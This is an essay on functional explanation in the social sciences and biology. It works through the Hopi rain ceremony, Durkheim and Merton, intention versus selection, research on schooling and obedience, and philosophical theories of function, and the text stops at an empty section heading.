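# Explaining social systems by their effects: function without intention

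## The problem of explaining a thing by its effects

A functional explanation explains why a thing exists or persists by citing one of its effects. The usual example from biology is that hearts exist to pump blood. Social scientists make similar claims about institutions, for example that rituals exist to bind groups or that the state exists to serve a ruling class. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* observes that the purpose in these social claims generally belongs to a society or a group rather than to any individual. Critics have found this mysterious.

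The standard case in sociology is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Pueblo people of Arizona. The ceremonies do not produce the abundant rain they are meant to bring, but the Hopi go on holding them. In *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton objected to observers who label the practice a superstition and stop there. He wrote that this is "name-calling" and leaves the behaviour unexplained. He left the question of whether the ceremonies bring rain to meteorologists, and thought sociologists should ask what they do for the people who take part. He suggested, crediting Émile Durkheim among others, that the ceremonies give the scattered members of a group a regular occasion to assemble and do something together, which strengthens their sense of being one group.

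In *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) give a version of the case in which the rain ceremony strengthens kinship ties. They call rain a "phantom function", meaning an effect that people intend an object or ritual to have but that it cannot have. Their other example is an amulet against ghosts. No ceremony has ever brought rain, so rain cannot explain why the ceremony has persisted.

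If the Hopi hold the ceremony because they believe it brings rain, that belief explains what they do, whether or not it is true. The remaining question is why the belief survives so many dry years. Merton passes over this possibility quickly. A practice does not need a hidden function to explain it just because it fails at its stated purpose.

### How an effect can come before its cause

Suppose, though, that Merton's suggestion is right and the ceremony persists because of the ties it strengthens. The stronger ties come after the ceremony. Whatever explains the ceremony must have helped cause it, and nothing can help cause an event that is already over. So it seems that the stronger ties cannot explain the ceremony.

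Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa state the general claim that to ascribe a function F to a thing X is to say that X is there because it does F. Read literally, that makes a thing depend on its own results. Turner, in *Cause, the Persistence of Teleology, and the Origins of the Philosophy*, describes the old discomfort as a sense that there is something "spooky" about future ends that pull events towards them. He also recalls Voltaire's mockery of a writer who held that the ocean has tides so that ships can enter port more easily.

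The way out is to notice that "the ceremony" can mean two things. It can mean one performance, on particular days in a particular year, or it can mean the practice, which consists of many performances. Call three successive performances C1, C2 and C3, and call the ties that the first two leave behind T1 and T2. The claim is then about a chain:

C1 → T1 → C2 → T2 → C3

Each cause comes before its effect. T1 helps to explain C2, but not C1, which produced T1. Together, the earlier effects help to explain why the practice still exists. "The Hopi hold the ceremony because it strengthens their ties" is a loose way of saying that past strengthening helped to produce later performances. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa report that philosophers require anyone who says that X is there because it does F to give a history of selection or reinforcement, in which the effects of earlier instances made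 later ones more likely.

The tides fail this requirement because a ship that enters harbour does not affect the next tide, so the chain has no second arrow. The ceremony could have a second arrow, but somebody has to show that it does. For this reason, according to AcaWiki's *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, the philosopher Harold Kincaid splits a functional claim into two premises: that A has the effect B, and that A persists because of B. Evidence that A has the effect B does not show that A persists because of it.

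Merton supports the first premise by citing "many observers" and says almost nothing about the second. Several different histories could fill that gap. People who feel close to their kin may be more willing to come back the next year. Elders may notice the gathering's effect and insist on holding it. Groups without such a ceremony may have drifted apart long ago, leaving only the ones that had it. Evidence for one of these histories would not establish the others.

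In Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa's account, the anthropologist reasons that the ties help the group survive. This closes the chain weakly, because a group must survive to keep holding ceremonies. But the group's survival does not explain why the Hopi dance for rain rather than hold a harvest feast, which would have gathered the same people. Sociologists call such a substitute a functional equivalent.

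### Four questions in one "why"

Even a complete chain does not explain its first link. C1 took place before any performance had strengthened any ties. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that selection of any kind can explain why people keep or copy one variant more than another, but the variant has to exist already. Somebody who asks why the Hopi hold a rain ceremony may therefore want any of four things.

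One question is how the practice began. It may have come from a vision, a borrowing from neighbours, a deliberate invention or an accident, and its origin need have nothing to do with group unity.

Another question is why the practice has continued since it began. The chain of effects may explain this, if it explains anything. Rival explanations include sincere belief, pressure from people who profit, and habit.

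Another question is what would happen if something disturbed the practice. Suppose the Hopi had kept the ceremony going by habit alone for generations, with no reason to question it, and then a long drought destroyed everyone's faith in its power over rain. Some families might miss the gathering and revive it for that reason. The social ties would then explain the ceremony's resilience, its disposition to survive a shock, although they had played no part in its history until then. A historian who studied only the years before the drought would find no evidence that the ties could sustain the ceremony.

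An observer can answer the remaining question, what the practice does now, without knowing its history. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa give the example of a knife that someone uses to tighten loose screws. That is what the knife does now, but it is not why the knife was made or why people still make knives.

Inferring an institution's origin from its present use produces bad history, as two examples from Durkheim's *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1982, first published in French in 1895) show. Roman law presumed that a married woman's husband was the father of her children, and the French code of Durkheim's day kept the rule almost unchanged. The rule protected the father's property rights over the children in Rome, but in modern France it chiefly protected the children. The oath began as a kind of judicial ordeal and became a solemn formality. Durkheim added that some customs have lost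 all use and continue by force of habit.

### Durkheim's rule

Durkheim drew from such cases the rule that an investigator should look separately for the cause that produces a social fact and the function it fulfils, and should generally look for the cause first. He complained that the sociologists of his time thought they had explained an institution once they had shown what it was good for. But a need does not create the thing that would satisfy it. A government without authority, for example, does not gain it merely because everyone feels the lack. Someone must establish the traditions and common spirit from which authority comes.

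He preferred the word "function" to "end" or "goal" because, in his view, social phenomena do not generally exist for the sake of their useful results. He set aside the question of whether anyone intended those results, which he considered too subjective for science. He also argued against treating purposes as the main force in history. People in the same circumstances choose different ends and means, he reasoned, so a history driven by purposes should show endless variety. Yet the same customs, such as the mock abduction of a bride, appear in societies with similar family systems. This argument is not very strong, because people who face similar problems may well choose similar solutions deliberately, and they also copy their neighbours.

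The rule separates two inquiries but allows the answer to one to figure in the other. Durkheim said so a page later, noting that an effect sometimes "restores energy" to its cause. Crime offends sentiments that a community shares, and the strength of those sentiments produces punishment. Punishment in turn keeps the sentiments strong, since they would weaken if offences went unpunished. This is the same chain as in the Hopi case, but it includes the middle step, in which each punishment helps to maintain the feelings that produce the next one.

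Later writers disagree about how far Durkheim went in this direction. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* attributes to him the claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that he took care not to assume this, and his text on the division of labour supports them. He traced its growth to the concentration of populations, which sharpened the struggle for existence and made unspecialised work a poor way to survive. People specialised because they found the alternatives he listed (emigration, suicide and crime) harder. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa also say that he avoided altogether the idea of a function that explains why a thing is there. The passage on punishment makes that hard to accept, at least for explanations of why a thing persists.

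Durkheim did hold that usefulness matters to survival in general. A useless practice takes effort and gives nothing back, he argued, so it is harmful, and if most practices were like that, social life would be impossible. Even if his premises are true, they show only that the total burden of useless practices must be limited. A society can keep many useless customs if it has effort to spare, and the argument can't show whether a particular ceremony is one of them.

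### Manifest and latent functions

Merton adapted the terms "manifest" and "latent" from Freud to stop sociologists from confusing people's motives with the consequences of their actions. Both kinds of function are objective consequences that help a specified unit (a person, a subgroup, a whole social or cultural system) to adjust or adapt. Participants intend a manifest function, but neither intend nor recognise a latent one. If the Hopi ceremony worked, rain would be its manifest function; its latent function is group identity. Merton insisted that motive and function vary independently.

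This proved useful as a direction for research. One of Merton's illustrations is the experiments on factory lighting at Western Electric's Hawthorne works. For about two and a half years the investigators varied the lighting and measured output. Output rose when they made the light brighter, when they made it dimmer, and in the control group, where they changed nothing. Merton compared the investigators to meteorologists measuring rainfall after a Hopi ceremony. They asked only later how the experiment itself was affecting the workers' view of themselves and relations within the group.

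The Hawthorne case also shows a limit of Merton's vocabulary. Finding that the experiment had unplanned social effects was a real discovery, but nothing in his account suggests that the company ran or continued the experiment because of them. By his definitions, a function must benefit some unit, but it need not influence whether the practice continues. A sociologist can therefore establish a latent function in Merton's sense without explaining why the practice exists. Yet Merton encourages readers to expect such an explanation when he complains that "superstition" fails to account for the Hopi ceremony.

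Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa complain that Merton used the word "latent" for consequences that are variously unintended, unrecognised, unanticipated, unofficial or undisclosed. A consequence can easily be one of these without being the others. A doctor who prescribes a drug may foresee its side effects without intending them. A Hopi elder might know that the ceremony brings distant relatives together and still hold it for the rain, in which case the gathering is unintended but recognised, and fits neither of Merton's definitions. In Merton's own analysis of the political machine, the party organisation that trades help and favours for support, the people involved know what they are doing, so the services were latent only in the sense that they were unofficial.

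If a function must be invisible to everyone involved, a participant's denial is no evidence against it, and the claim that it exists becomes very hard to refute. Jon Elster, a leading critic of functional explanation, nevertheless included both "unintended" and "unrecognised" in his conditions for a valid one. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call this "an enormous mistake", and they seem to be right about recognition, since T1 in the chain above can help to produce C2 whether or not anybody notices. The "unintended" condition is easier to defend. If the Hopi held the ceremony in order to strengthen their ties, their intention would already explain it, and talk of functions would add little.

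Much of the confusion comes from the everyday phrase "what it is for", which covers several different claims. An intention is what an agent wants to bring about by acting, as the dancers want rain. A selected function is the effect that explains, through past selection or reinforcement, why a thing is still there. A role function is what a part contributes to a capacity of some larger system, whatever the part's history. A goal-directed system, with or without a mind, returns to an outcome after disturbance and can reach it by several routes, as a thermostat and furnace hold a room at one temperature. A by-product, by contrast, is an effect that plays no part in explaining why the thing exists or persists, such as the thump of a beating heart. The ties that a rain ceremony strengthens could be a selected function, a role function or a by-product, and Merton's description of the Hopi is compatible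 with each.

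## Intention: purposes that somebody has

An effect can explain its cause most simply when somebody wants that effect. A woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes that the café on the other side sells it. This is an intentional explanation, which explains an action by what an agent wanted and believed. Her desire and belief both come before she crosses, so the explanation raises no puzzle about time. The coffee itself does not cause her to cross, so the explanation holds even if the café turns out to be closed.

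Unlike explanations by intention, functional explanations that rest on selection or reinforcement require the effect to occur. The wish for rain can explain the Hopi ceremony even though no rain comes, but stronger kinship ties can explain it only if the ceremony strengthens them.

Intentional explanations can also fail because people often have one reason for doing something but act on another. The woman may want coffee, know that the café sells it, and cross only to avoid a former colleague. So showing that somebody stood to gain from an effect and knew it would follow does not establish that they acted to bring it about. Plans and records from before the act help, since nobody can have written them afterwards as an excuse. Choices between options usually help more. Suppose a town council buys benches for two with an armrest in the middle, and says that armrests help elderly people to stand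 up. Armrests at the ends would do that just as well, but would leave room for someone to lie down and sleep. If the council paid extra for the middle armrest, a wish to keep people from sleeping there explains the choice, while its stated reason does not.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects

Moral philosophers separate intending an effect from merely expecting it when they discuss the doctrine of double effect, a principle of Catholic moral philosophy. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the doctrine at least to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to cause on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at military targets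 and foresees that civilians will die. Both may be equally certain of causing the same number of deaths.

The moral doctrine is controversial, but the psychological difference does not depend on it. Suppose the civilians leave the town the night before the raid. The tactical bomber flies anyway, probably with relief, while the terror bomber has lost his reason for flying and starts to look for another town. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who gave the case its best-known modern form, connected intention with planning. On his account, people who intend an effect look for means to it and drop other plans that would get in its way, while people who only foresee the effect do neither.

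The bombs may also break a water main that appears on nobody's map. Nobody foresaw that effect, so it cannot help explain the raid, but it could influence later raids. A commander who sees that the flooded town surrendered early may order attacks on other water mains, and from then on he intends the flooding. Or he may notice only that raids on towns of a certain kind go well, and order more of them without knowing why they succeed. The flooding then reinforces the practice although nobody intends it.

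A foreseen side effect explains less than people tend to assume. Officials who close rural clinics to save money may know perfectly well that the villages will empty. Their knowledge shows that they accepted this cost, and it may be grounds for blaming them, but it does not show that they closed the clinics in order to empty the villages. (Whether the distinction applies to a whole system, which may have no planner, is a separate problem.)

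### When a group has a purpose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes a teleological account, on which people act jointly when they all pursue an end that none of them can reach alone. An army in battle does this at two levels. The members of a mortar squad work together to destroy the enemy's guns, the pilots to give cover from the air, and the infantry to take the ground, and these results together serve the further end of defeating the enemy. A crowd leaving a stadium may move just as smoothly, and may wear a path across a lawn that is useful to everyone who comes later, but nobody intended the path because each person only wanted to reach the station.

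Many soldiers fight for pay and do not care who wins. The entry raises this as an objection and replies briefly that people can act jointly for individual ends. A fuller answer may be that only those who decide what the others do need to have the purpose, as long as pay or discipline gets the others to do it.

Voters have less in common. Only the people who voted for Barack Obama aimed at his victory, though on this account all the voters shared the aim that whoever got the most votes should win. Members of a parliament are often in the same position. One may vote for a school bill in order to spread the Bible, and another in order to train better soldiers. Both want the bill to pass, but they share no further purpose. A historian will therefore not find a single "purpose of the law", but can still find out which arguments won over enough members to pass it.

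A committee can even reach a decision that every member would reject. Suppose a university grants tenure only to candidates who are excellent in three areas, and that the three members of a committee judge a candidate as follows:

| Member | Teaching | Research | Administration | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

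The candidate loses unanimously if the members vote on tenure directly, but gets tenure if they vote on each area and accept what follows. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use such paradoxes to argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with reasoning that does not reduce to that of their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that both procedures consist of individuals who vote and then draw conclusions in their own heads. The disagreement matters little for explaining institutions. Either way, the committee has a procedure that people adopted and probably minutes that a historian can read, while claims about what "society" or "capitalism" wants have no such support.

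### Hidden motives

The same entry allows that members of a group may pursue a collective end unconsciously, without anyone having put it into words. Such ends may well exist, but allowing them makes it very easy to attribute purposes. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that when a practice benefits people who deny wanting the benefit, it is easy to speculate that those people have a hidden agenda, or a goal they keep secret even from themselves. They think such speculation led a generation of sociologists to regard all functional explanations as something like conspiracy theories.

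The bench example shows what evidence could support speculation about a motive. A council that hides its motive may reveal it in private letters. It will also pursue the same effect elsewhere, so if people start to sleep in the bus shelters instead, it will find a reason to change the shelters. A council that deceives itself leaves no such letters and denies the motive sincerely, but it makes much the same choices. It may also avoid questions that could have awkward answers, for example by never asking elderly residents which bench they prefer.

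Suppose a parks department buys whatever benches are on offer and replaces any that draw complaints. Residents complain about benches that people sleep on. After twenty years, most of the town's benches have a middle armrest, although nobody in the department thought about sleepers or noticed the pattern. The armrests then have the selected function of keeping sleepers away, though no one at the department intended it.

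The two histories are easiest to tell apart in a new situation. People with a motive, even one they do not acknowledge, can act before an effect has occurred, because they expect it. Selection and reinforcement operate only after there are results. If the town opens a new park, the council with a hidden motive will order middle armrests from the start, while the parks department will buy a mixture again and take years to settle on armrests. The test is imperfect, since the department might copy the benches it already has. There is also no sharp line between self-deception and reinforcement. A manager who feels better after meetings in which nobody argues may gradually stop inviting people who argue. It may not be possible to say whether that is a motive or a habit shaped by its rewards.

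### Why an intended effect may not be the selected one

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa argue that intentions play a part in many histories of selection but are neither necessary nor sufficient for a selected function. Their example of a function the founders did not intend comes from the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA), which started with a narrow religious mission. The YMCA depended on people who paid for its programmes, and its local secretaries answered to local boards and had no elaborate ideology to defend. Over time it admitted people of all ages and religions, and its aim shifted from winning converts to developing character through exercise and social activities.

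If the gymnasiums spread because they attracted paying members, that effect explains why the YMCA still has them, whatever its founders wanted. But somebody at each branch decided to build a gymnasium, presumably expecting people to come. The case therefore shows that something can have a selected function the founders didn't intend, but not that selection in society can happen without any intentions. The parks department example comes closer to showing that, though it is imaginary.

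The amulet against ghosts shows that intention is not sufficient. Its maker and its buyer both mean it to ward off ghosts, but as with the Hopi and rain, an effect that never happens cannot keep the practice going. Other effects could sustain it. An amulet may calm its owner, and an owner who meets no ghosts may credit the amulet and recommend it to a neighbour. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa add that many makers and users know the amulet does not work and play along for other reasons.

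The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues instead that design is itself a kind of selection. A designer imagines several versions of a tool, rejects those she expects to work badly, and builds the one she expects to work best. The selection is "virtual" because it happens in her mind, but the chosen version exists because of what it is supposed to do. This view can account for the purposes of new tools. The first vegetable peeler was surely for peeling vegetables, although there were no earlier peelers whose success could explain that purpose.

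Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reply that design is better understood as a source of variation. It introduces a new kind of thing, and what happens next determines whether people keep making it. The effect that makes a thing spread may differ from the one its designer intended. In an example they take from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, the air-filled bicycle tyre was meant to reduce vibration, but producers later presented it to other customers as a way to go faster.

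The amulet is also a counterexample to Griffiths's virtual selection. Its maker may have imagined several designs and chosen the one most likely to repel ghosts, so virtual selection would give the amulet a function it has never performed. The disagreement is partly about words. An intentional explanation already accounts for the first peeler, and selection can account for the millions that followed. A designer who builds five prototypes and keeps the one that peels best is selecting among actual effects, so the word "virtual" is unnecessary there.

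### Schools and the needs of employers

Schools are a good case for applying these distinctions because scholars have explained the same feature of schools in several of these ways. In *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976), the economists Bowles and Gintis argued that American education reproduces the workforce that capitalism needs. They called the mechanism the correspondence principle, meaning that relations within schools resemble relations at work. Teachers direct pupils as managers direct workers. Pupils have little control over what they study, and they work for grades as employees work for wages. Lower levels of schooling stress following rules, which suits the lowest-level jobs, while elite colleges expect students to absorb the institution's norms and work without close supervision.

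Some of their evidence came from personality ratings. Their colleague Peter Meyer scored the 237 seniors at a high school in New York State on sixteen personality measures. These predicted grades nearly as well as test scores did (a multiple correlation of 0.63, against 0.77). Among pupils with similar test scores, those seen as dependable and punctual got better grades, and those seen as creative or independent got worse ones. Richard Edwards had used the same measures on 240 Boston-area workers and found that supervisors favoured much the same traits.

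The evidence comes from one school and one group of workers, who were employed in government offices rather than capitalist firms. Better samples would still leave a larger gap. The ratings show that schools and supervisors reward similar people, but not that schools make people that way, and still less that schools have their present form because employers benefit from it. Teachers with thirty children to manage have their own reasons to like punctual and dependable ones.

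Bowles and Gintis did not think the fit between school and work maintained itself. They argued that people acquire new needs as they satisfy old ones, which disturbs the fit, so the reproduction of workers' outlook "cannot be the simple unintended by-product of social experience". They concluded that people must consciously organise social relations to secure it. Their argument supports only the weaker conclusion that something must keep restoring the fit, and this need not be a plan. According to their own book, working-class parents tend to favour strict schools because they have learned at work that submission to authority helps a person keep a job. If such parents get the schools they want, the pattern can continue without any employer thinking about it.

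Critics read the book as functionalist. Bowles and Gintis (2001), in *Schooling in Capitalist America Revisited*, called this reading misguided because they had devoted three chapters to how the school system came about. They wrote that the benefits employers "correctly" anticipated "loom large" in that history. If so, the explanation is at least partly intentional, and it needs evidence about what employers wanted and how they got it. Bowles and Gintis also conceded that they might have misunderstood the causal mechanism, since they had stressed pressure from the labour market and neglected pressure from democratic politics.

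One model describes how schools can spread a habit such as subservience even when it harms the people who acquire it. Children start with their parents' traits and then meet teachers, who may have different ones. Pupils who notice a difference look at which trait is rewarded in school, and some switch. If most teachers display the harmful trait, it can persist when it would otherwise die out. But the model takes the teachers and rewards as given, so it cannot explain why anyone set schools up that way.

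### Paglayan's evidence on schools and order

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has looked for the answer in the history of the state. In her book *Raised to Obey* (2024) she argues that governments built primary school systems mainly to make the lower classes obedient, and that they did so after internal conflict had frightened them. The book's enrolment figures cover 42 countries in Europe and the Americas from 1828 onwards, according to Matus (2025), in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*

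She tested the effect of civil wars statistically, using 40 countries in Europe and Latin America. Twenty-three had a civil war for which she could find enrolment figures from before and after. She followed each country from ten years before the war to twenty years after it began, and used countries without a civil war to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Twelve of the wars were under non-democratic governments. In those countries an average of 20% of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school before the war, and 32% within twenty years of its end. Paglayan estimates that war accounted for 11.2 percentage points of growth. The two groups of countries had followed similar trends beforehand, and banking crises, another kind of shock, had no such effect.

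She admits that other upheavals may have hit the war-torn countries at the same time. The timing is also weak evidence of motive, since a government might build schools after a war to placate the rebels or to revive the economy. To study motive, she turned to Chile, where in 1859 rebels in the northern mining province of Atacama fought the central government for several months. Congress had rejected national primary education bills in 1843 and 1849, but it passed one in 1860.

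President Manuel Montt mentioned primary schools only briefly in his addresses to Congress in 1857 and 1858, and seemed satisfied with their growth. In 1859, a month after the war ended, he blamed the disorder on the "evil passions and ignorance of the masses" and told Congress that a system of common schools was its most urgent task.

A president who wants a law will use whatever argument he thinks will pass it, so the speech is better evidence of what could persuade Congress than of what Montt privately wanted. How the government spent the money is stronger evidence. It expanded schooling most in Atacama. In provinces where it had easily put down the revolt, it expanded schooling only slightly more than in provinces that had never rebelled. One of those provinces, Coquimbo, also depended on mining, so a wish to help the mining industry does not explain the pattern. A wish to please the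 rebels does not explain it either, because they had wanted the Church out of public affairs and the schools they got were heavily Catholic.

There are similar records from other countries. Econlib's *Obedience School* quotes Paglayan's account of Prussia, where the king worried that educated peasants would leave for the cities. His advisers proposed a separate rural curriculum so that what village children learned would not help them get jobs in the cities. It is hard to see why a government that mainly wanted skilled workers would do this. UC San Diego, where Paglayan teaches, adds that Massachusetts passed its first education law after Shays' Rebellion, a revolt of the 1780s, and that access to schooling grew faster in Colombia after the civil conflict of 1948 to 1958.

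The main rival explanations work poorly as general accounts. Prussia expanded its schools before it industrialised, while England led the Industrial Revolution but lagged behind in schooling. Paglayan used data on 109 countries over 200 years in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* and found that democratisation had little or no average effect on primary enrolment.

### How the archives change the explanation

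Laws, speeches and letters to ministers show that some of the people who built the schools wanted them to produce obedience. A sociologist who knew only the classrooms, with silent lines and punishments for talking back, might have called obedience a latent function of schooling, one that nobody intended or recognised. Given the founders' intentions, we can explain why governments founded the schools without showing that obedient pupils led to bigger school budgets, or even that the schools worked. Paglayan says explicitly that her argument concerns motives and that schooling may have failed to produce order, or even encouraged unrest. Such a failure would leave her explanation intact, but it would refute the claim that schools persist because they produce order.

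For the same reason, Paglayan's evidence about founders cannot explain why schools have their present form. In the interview *What Are Schools For?*, she argues that modern education systems still bear the imprint of their original goal. That may be true, but somebody has to show what has preserved the imprint, whether habit, cost, later governments with the same aim or something else. *Raised to Obey*, the Cato Institute's review of her book, calls the historical evidence "novel and powerful" but suggests that she blames indoctrination for too much of what happens in schools today.

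In *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* (Education Next, 2025), the historian Jonathan Zimmerman complains that Paglayan never makes clear who counts as an elite or how she knows what motivated them. He also thinks she chose her American evidence to fit her argument. For example, she quotes Thomas Jefferson on schools as guarantors of peace and order but leaves out his hope that they would teach citizens to keep watch on their leaders. Most white men in the United States could vote before the movement for common schools began in the 1830s, and the American Civil War did not set off the kind of state school-building that she finds elsewhere. Southern states did start school systems after that war, under pressure from newly enfranchised African Americans.

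Paglayan answers the question about motives reasonably well for Chile, where she can point to a named president, a vote and a map of new schools. Her answer is much weaker where she relies on a few quotations. The American cases suggest that fear of disorder is one of several routes to mass schooling.

Zimmerman also notes that many poor families wanted schools as a way to improve their own lives and sometimes to make society fairer. Matus similarly complains that teachers, parents and pupils hardly appear in the book as people who act. Czech-language schools under Austro-Hungarian rule helped to revive a national culture outside the official system, and Romanian teachers resisted reforms from above. Such resistance, like that of pupils who ignore their teachers, rarely leaves a trace in the archives, while ministers write memoranda. A historian who works from official records will therefore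 find intentions at the top more easily than anywhere else.

This matters for the enrolment figures too, because a child counts as enrolled only if a government provides a school and a family sends the child to it. Fear of revolt may explain why governments provided schools, but it cannot explain why families sent their children, unless the state forced them to. Chilean inspectors complained for years that parents were indifferent to schooling, and parents who did send their children presumably had their own reasons.

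## Function in evolution: effects that were selected

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but biologists say that the heart's function is to pump. They often mean that pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. Nobody planned the heart, so this explanation cannot depend on anyone's intention.

Through natural selection, a trait can exist because of its effects, even though nobody intended them. Among the distant ancestors of today's vertebrates, some animals had vessels that moved blood a little better than others did. Those animals got more oxygen to their muscles and on average left more offspring, who inherited the genes for the better pump. After many generations almost every animal in the population had it, and further improvements built on it. So hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped. Earlier hearts also thumped,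 but the noise does not explain why hearts exist, because an animal with a silent heart that pumped equally well would have left just as many offspring.

This is the same kind of chain as in the Hopi case, with hearts in place of ceremonies.

The philosopher Robert Cummins thought that this reasoning misunderstood evolution. He argued that an animal has a heart because its genes specify one, and that the usefulness of hearts does not change genes. Mutations change them at random, and selection only removes some of the animals that carry the mutations. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replied that Cummins had shown only that functions do not explain which mutations occur, and that they can still explain which mutations exist today. If a mutation gives an animal a more efficient heart, and so more endurance when it hunts or flees, the mutation spreads because of what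 that heart does.

This reply does not answer all of Cummins's point. A particular zebra seems to have stripes because of the genes it inherited and how they guided its growth. The philosopher Justin Garson suspects that selection cannot explain such individual facts, only why stripes occur among zebras in general. The leading theory is that zebras have stripes because biting flies avoid landing on them. A selected trait need not be common. About 1% of male ruffs, a wading bird, look like females, and selection may keep the type going at that low level. As with the zebra's stripes, an effect of a custom might explain why the custom is widespread without explaining why one particular village has it.

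### Wright's two clauses and a leaking hose

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a very short analysis of function. The function of X is Z if:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z happens as a result of X's being there.

The heart's pumping passes both tests, while its thumping passes only the second. Wright mainly wanted to separate functions from lucky benefits, such as a nose holding up glasses.

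Definitions of function before Wright's ran to six lines or more. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, traces the difference to a change in what philosophers expected of an explanation. Carl Hempel and others had required that an explanation allow one to infer the thing explained, but one cannot infer that an animal has a heart from its need to have its blood moved. Wright required only that an explanation rule out some alternatives or make them less likely, and the effects of earlier hearts can do that.

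Christopher Boorse gave a famous counterexample in *Wright on Functions* (1976). A scientist runs a rubber hose from a tank of chlorine gas to a laser, and the hose springs a leak. He notices it, but before he can mend it he breathes in the gas and passes out. The leak releases gas, so it passes test (b). It also passes test (a), because he would have mended the leak if it had not released the gas that knocked him out. Wright's analysis therefore implies that the leak's function is to release the gas, which hardly anyone would accept. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream stays in place only because it is holding up a larger one.

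These cases count against Wright's definition, but the explanations in them are good. The leak does persist because of what it does. A historian could likewise explain a government office's survival by showing that it got every auditor who looked into it dismissed. But calling the dismissals the office's function suggests that a history of such effects, rather than one lucky escape, has shaped the office.

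### Copying, selection and failure

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, working independently in the 1980s, each added the missing history. Roughly, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, or a copy of such a copy, and exists because they did F (Millikan 1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*). Millikan calls this "proper function", and it corresponds to what this report has called selected function. The leak has no proper function because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that gassed scientists.

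Neander defines function directly in terms of natural selection. A part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors or their relatives to reproduce, and that caused selection of the genes behind the part. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, showed that definitions of this family differ in more than wording and fall into a strong version and a weak one. The strong version requires that the trait won out over alternatives because of its effect, while the weak version requires only that the effect helped ancestors to reproduce and so to pass the trait on. Only the weak version can apply to a trait that has had no alternatives. For example, a festival that every village in a region has always held could have a function only in the weak sense.

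William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have meant that selection had favoured pumping when he described its function. Millikan and Neander both had to deal with this objection. Millikan answered that she was describing what functions turned out to be, not what people have in mind when they use the word. Chemists did the same when they found that water is H₂O, though people could recognise water long before that. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), instead defended the theory as an analysis of a concept that modern biologists use and Harvey need not have shared.

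The appeal to history also explains how things can malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did rather than on its present condition. Millikan asks what makes a broken can opener a can opener. Resemblance is not enough, since a piece of driftwood that looks like an oar is not an oar. Nor can the answer depend on what most things of the kind achieve, because a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate.

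Godfrey-Smith points out that malfunction is also possible under role functions, where a part's function is its contribution to a capacity of a larger system. A part malfunctions in this sense if it cannot do what other parts of its kind do in such systems. This test works well for hearts, most of which pump, but less well for mating displays if most of them fail.

Garson calls functions normative only in the sense that a thing can fail to perform them. When biologists say that a heart is "supposed to" pump, they do not mean that pumping is good. Similarly, a torturer's thumbscrew with a stripped thread is malfunctioning, even though the failure is good for the victim.

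Millikan accepted an odd consequence of her theory. If scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of you, the double's heart would beat like yours but have no function, because it would have no history. The same would be true of its eyes and of its scratching when it itches. Millikan compared the double to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to deceive people. She argued that in reality nothing so complicated and well organised arises without the right kind of history, so such organisation is excellent evidence of function but is not what gives a thing its function.

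A surgeon would still treat the double's heart like any other, because she needs to know what it does for the body. The example is therefore a good reason to keep a second sense of "function" for her purposes, but it does not count against Millikan's account of why ordinary hearts exist. Institutions that start suddenly are a more realistic example of the same kind. If a convention drafts a constitution in one summer, the drafters' intentions explain the offices it creates. Those offices cannot have selected functions until their effects have kept them going or caused them to be copied.

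### Selection of a thing and selection for an effect

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to illustrate a useful distinction. The toy is a closed tube containing several shelves, with holes that get smaller from the top shelf to the bottom one. Inside are balls of various sizes. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When the child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom.

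There was selection *of* green balls, because green balls got through, but the selection was *for* small size, because being small let them through. A small red ball would have fallen just as far, and a large green one would have stuck. A selected function is an effect that there was selection for. The heart's selected function is therefore pumping, although there was also selection of hearts that thump.

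The toy is easy to understand because anyone can see the holes or drop in a small red ball. Real cases are harder when two effects always occur together. If every observed performance of a ceremony both gathers distant kin and gives the elders an audience, the ceremony's survival doesn't show which effect explains it. An investigator has to find performances that had only one of the effects, or learn how people decide whether to hold the next one.

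### Useful traits without selected functions

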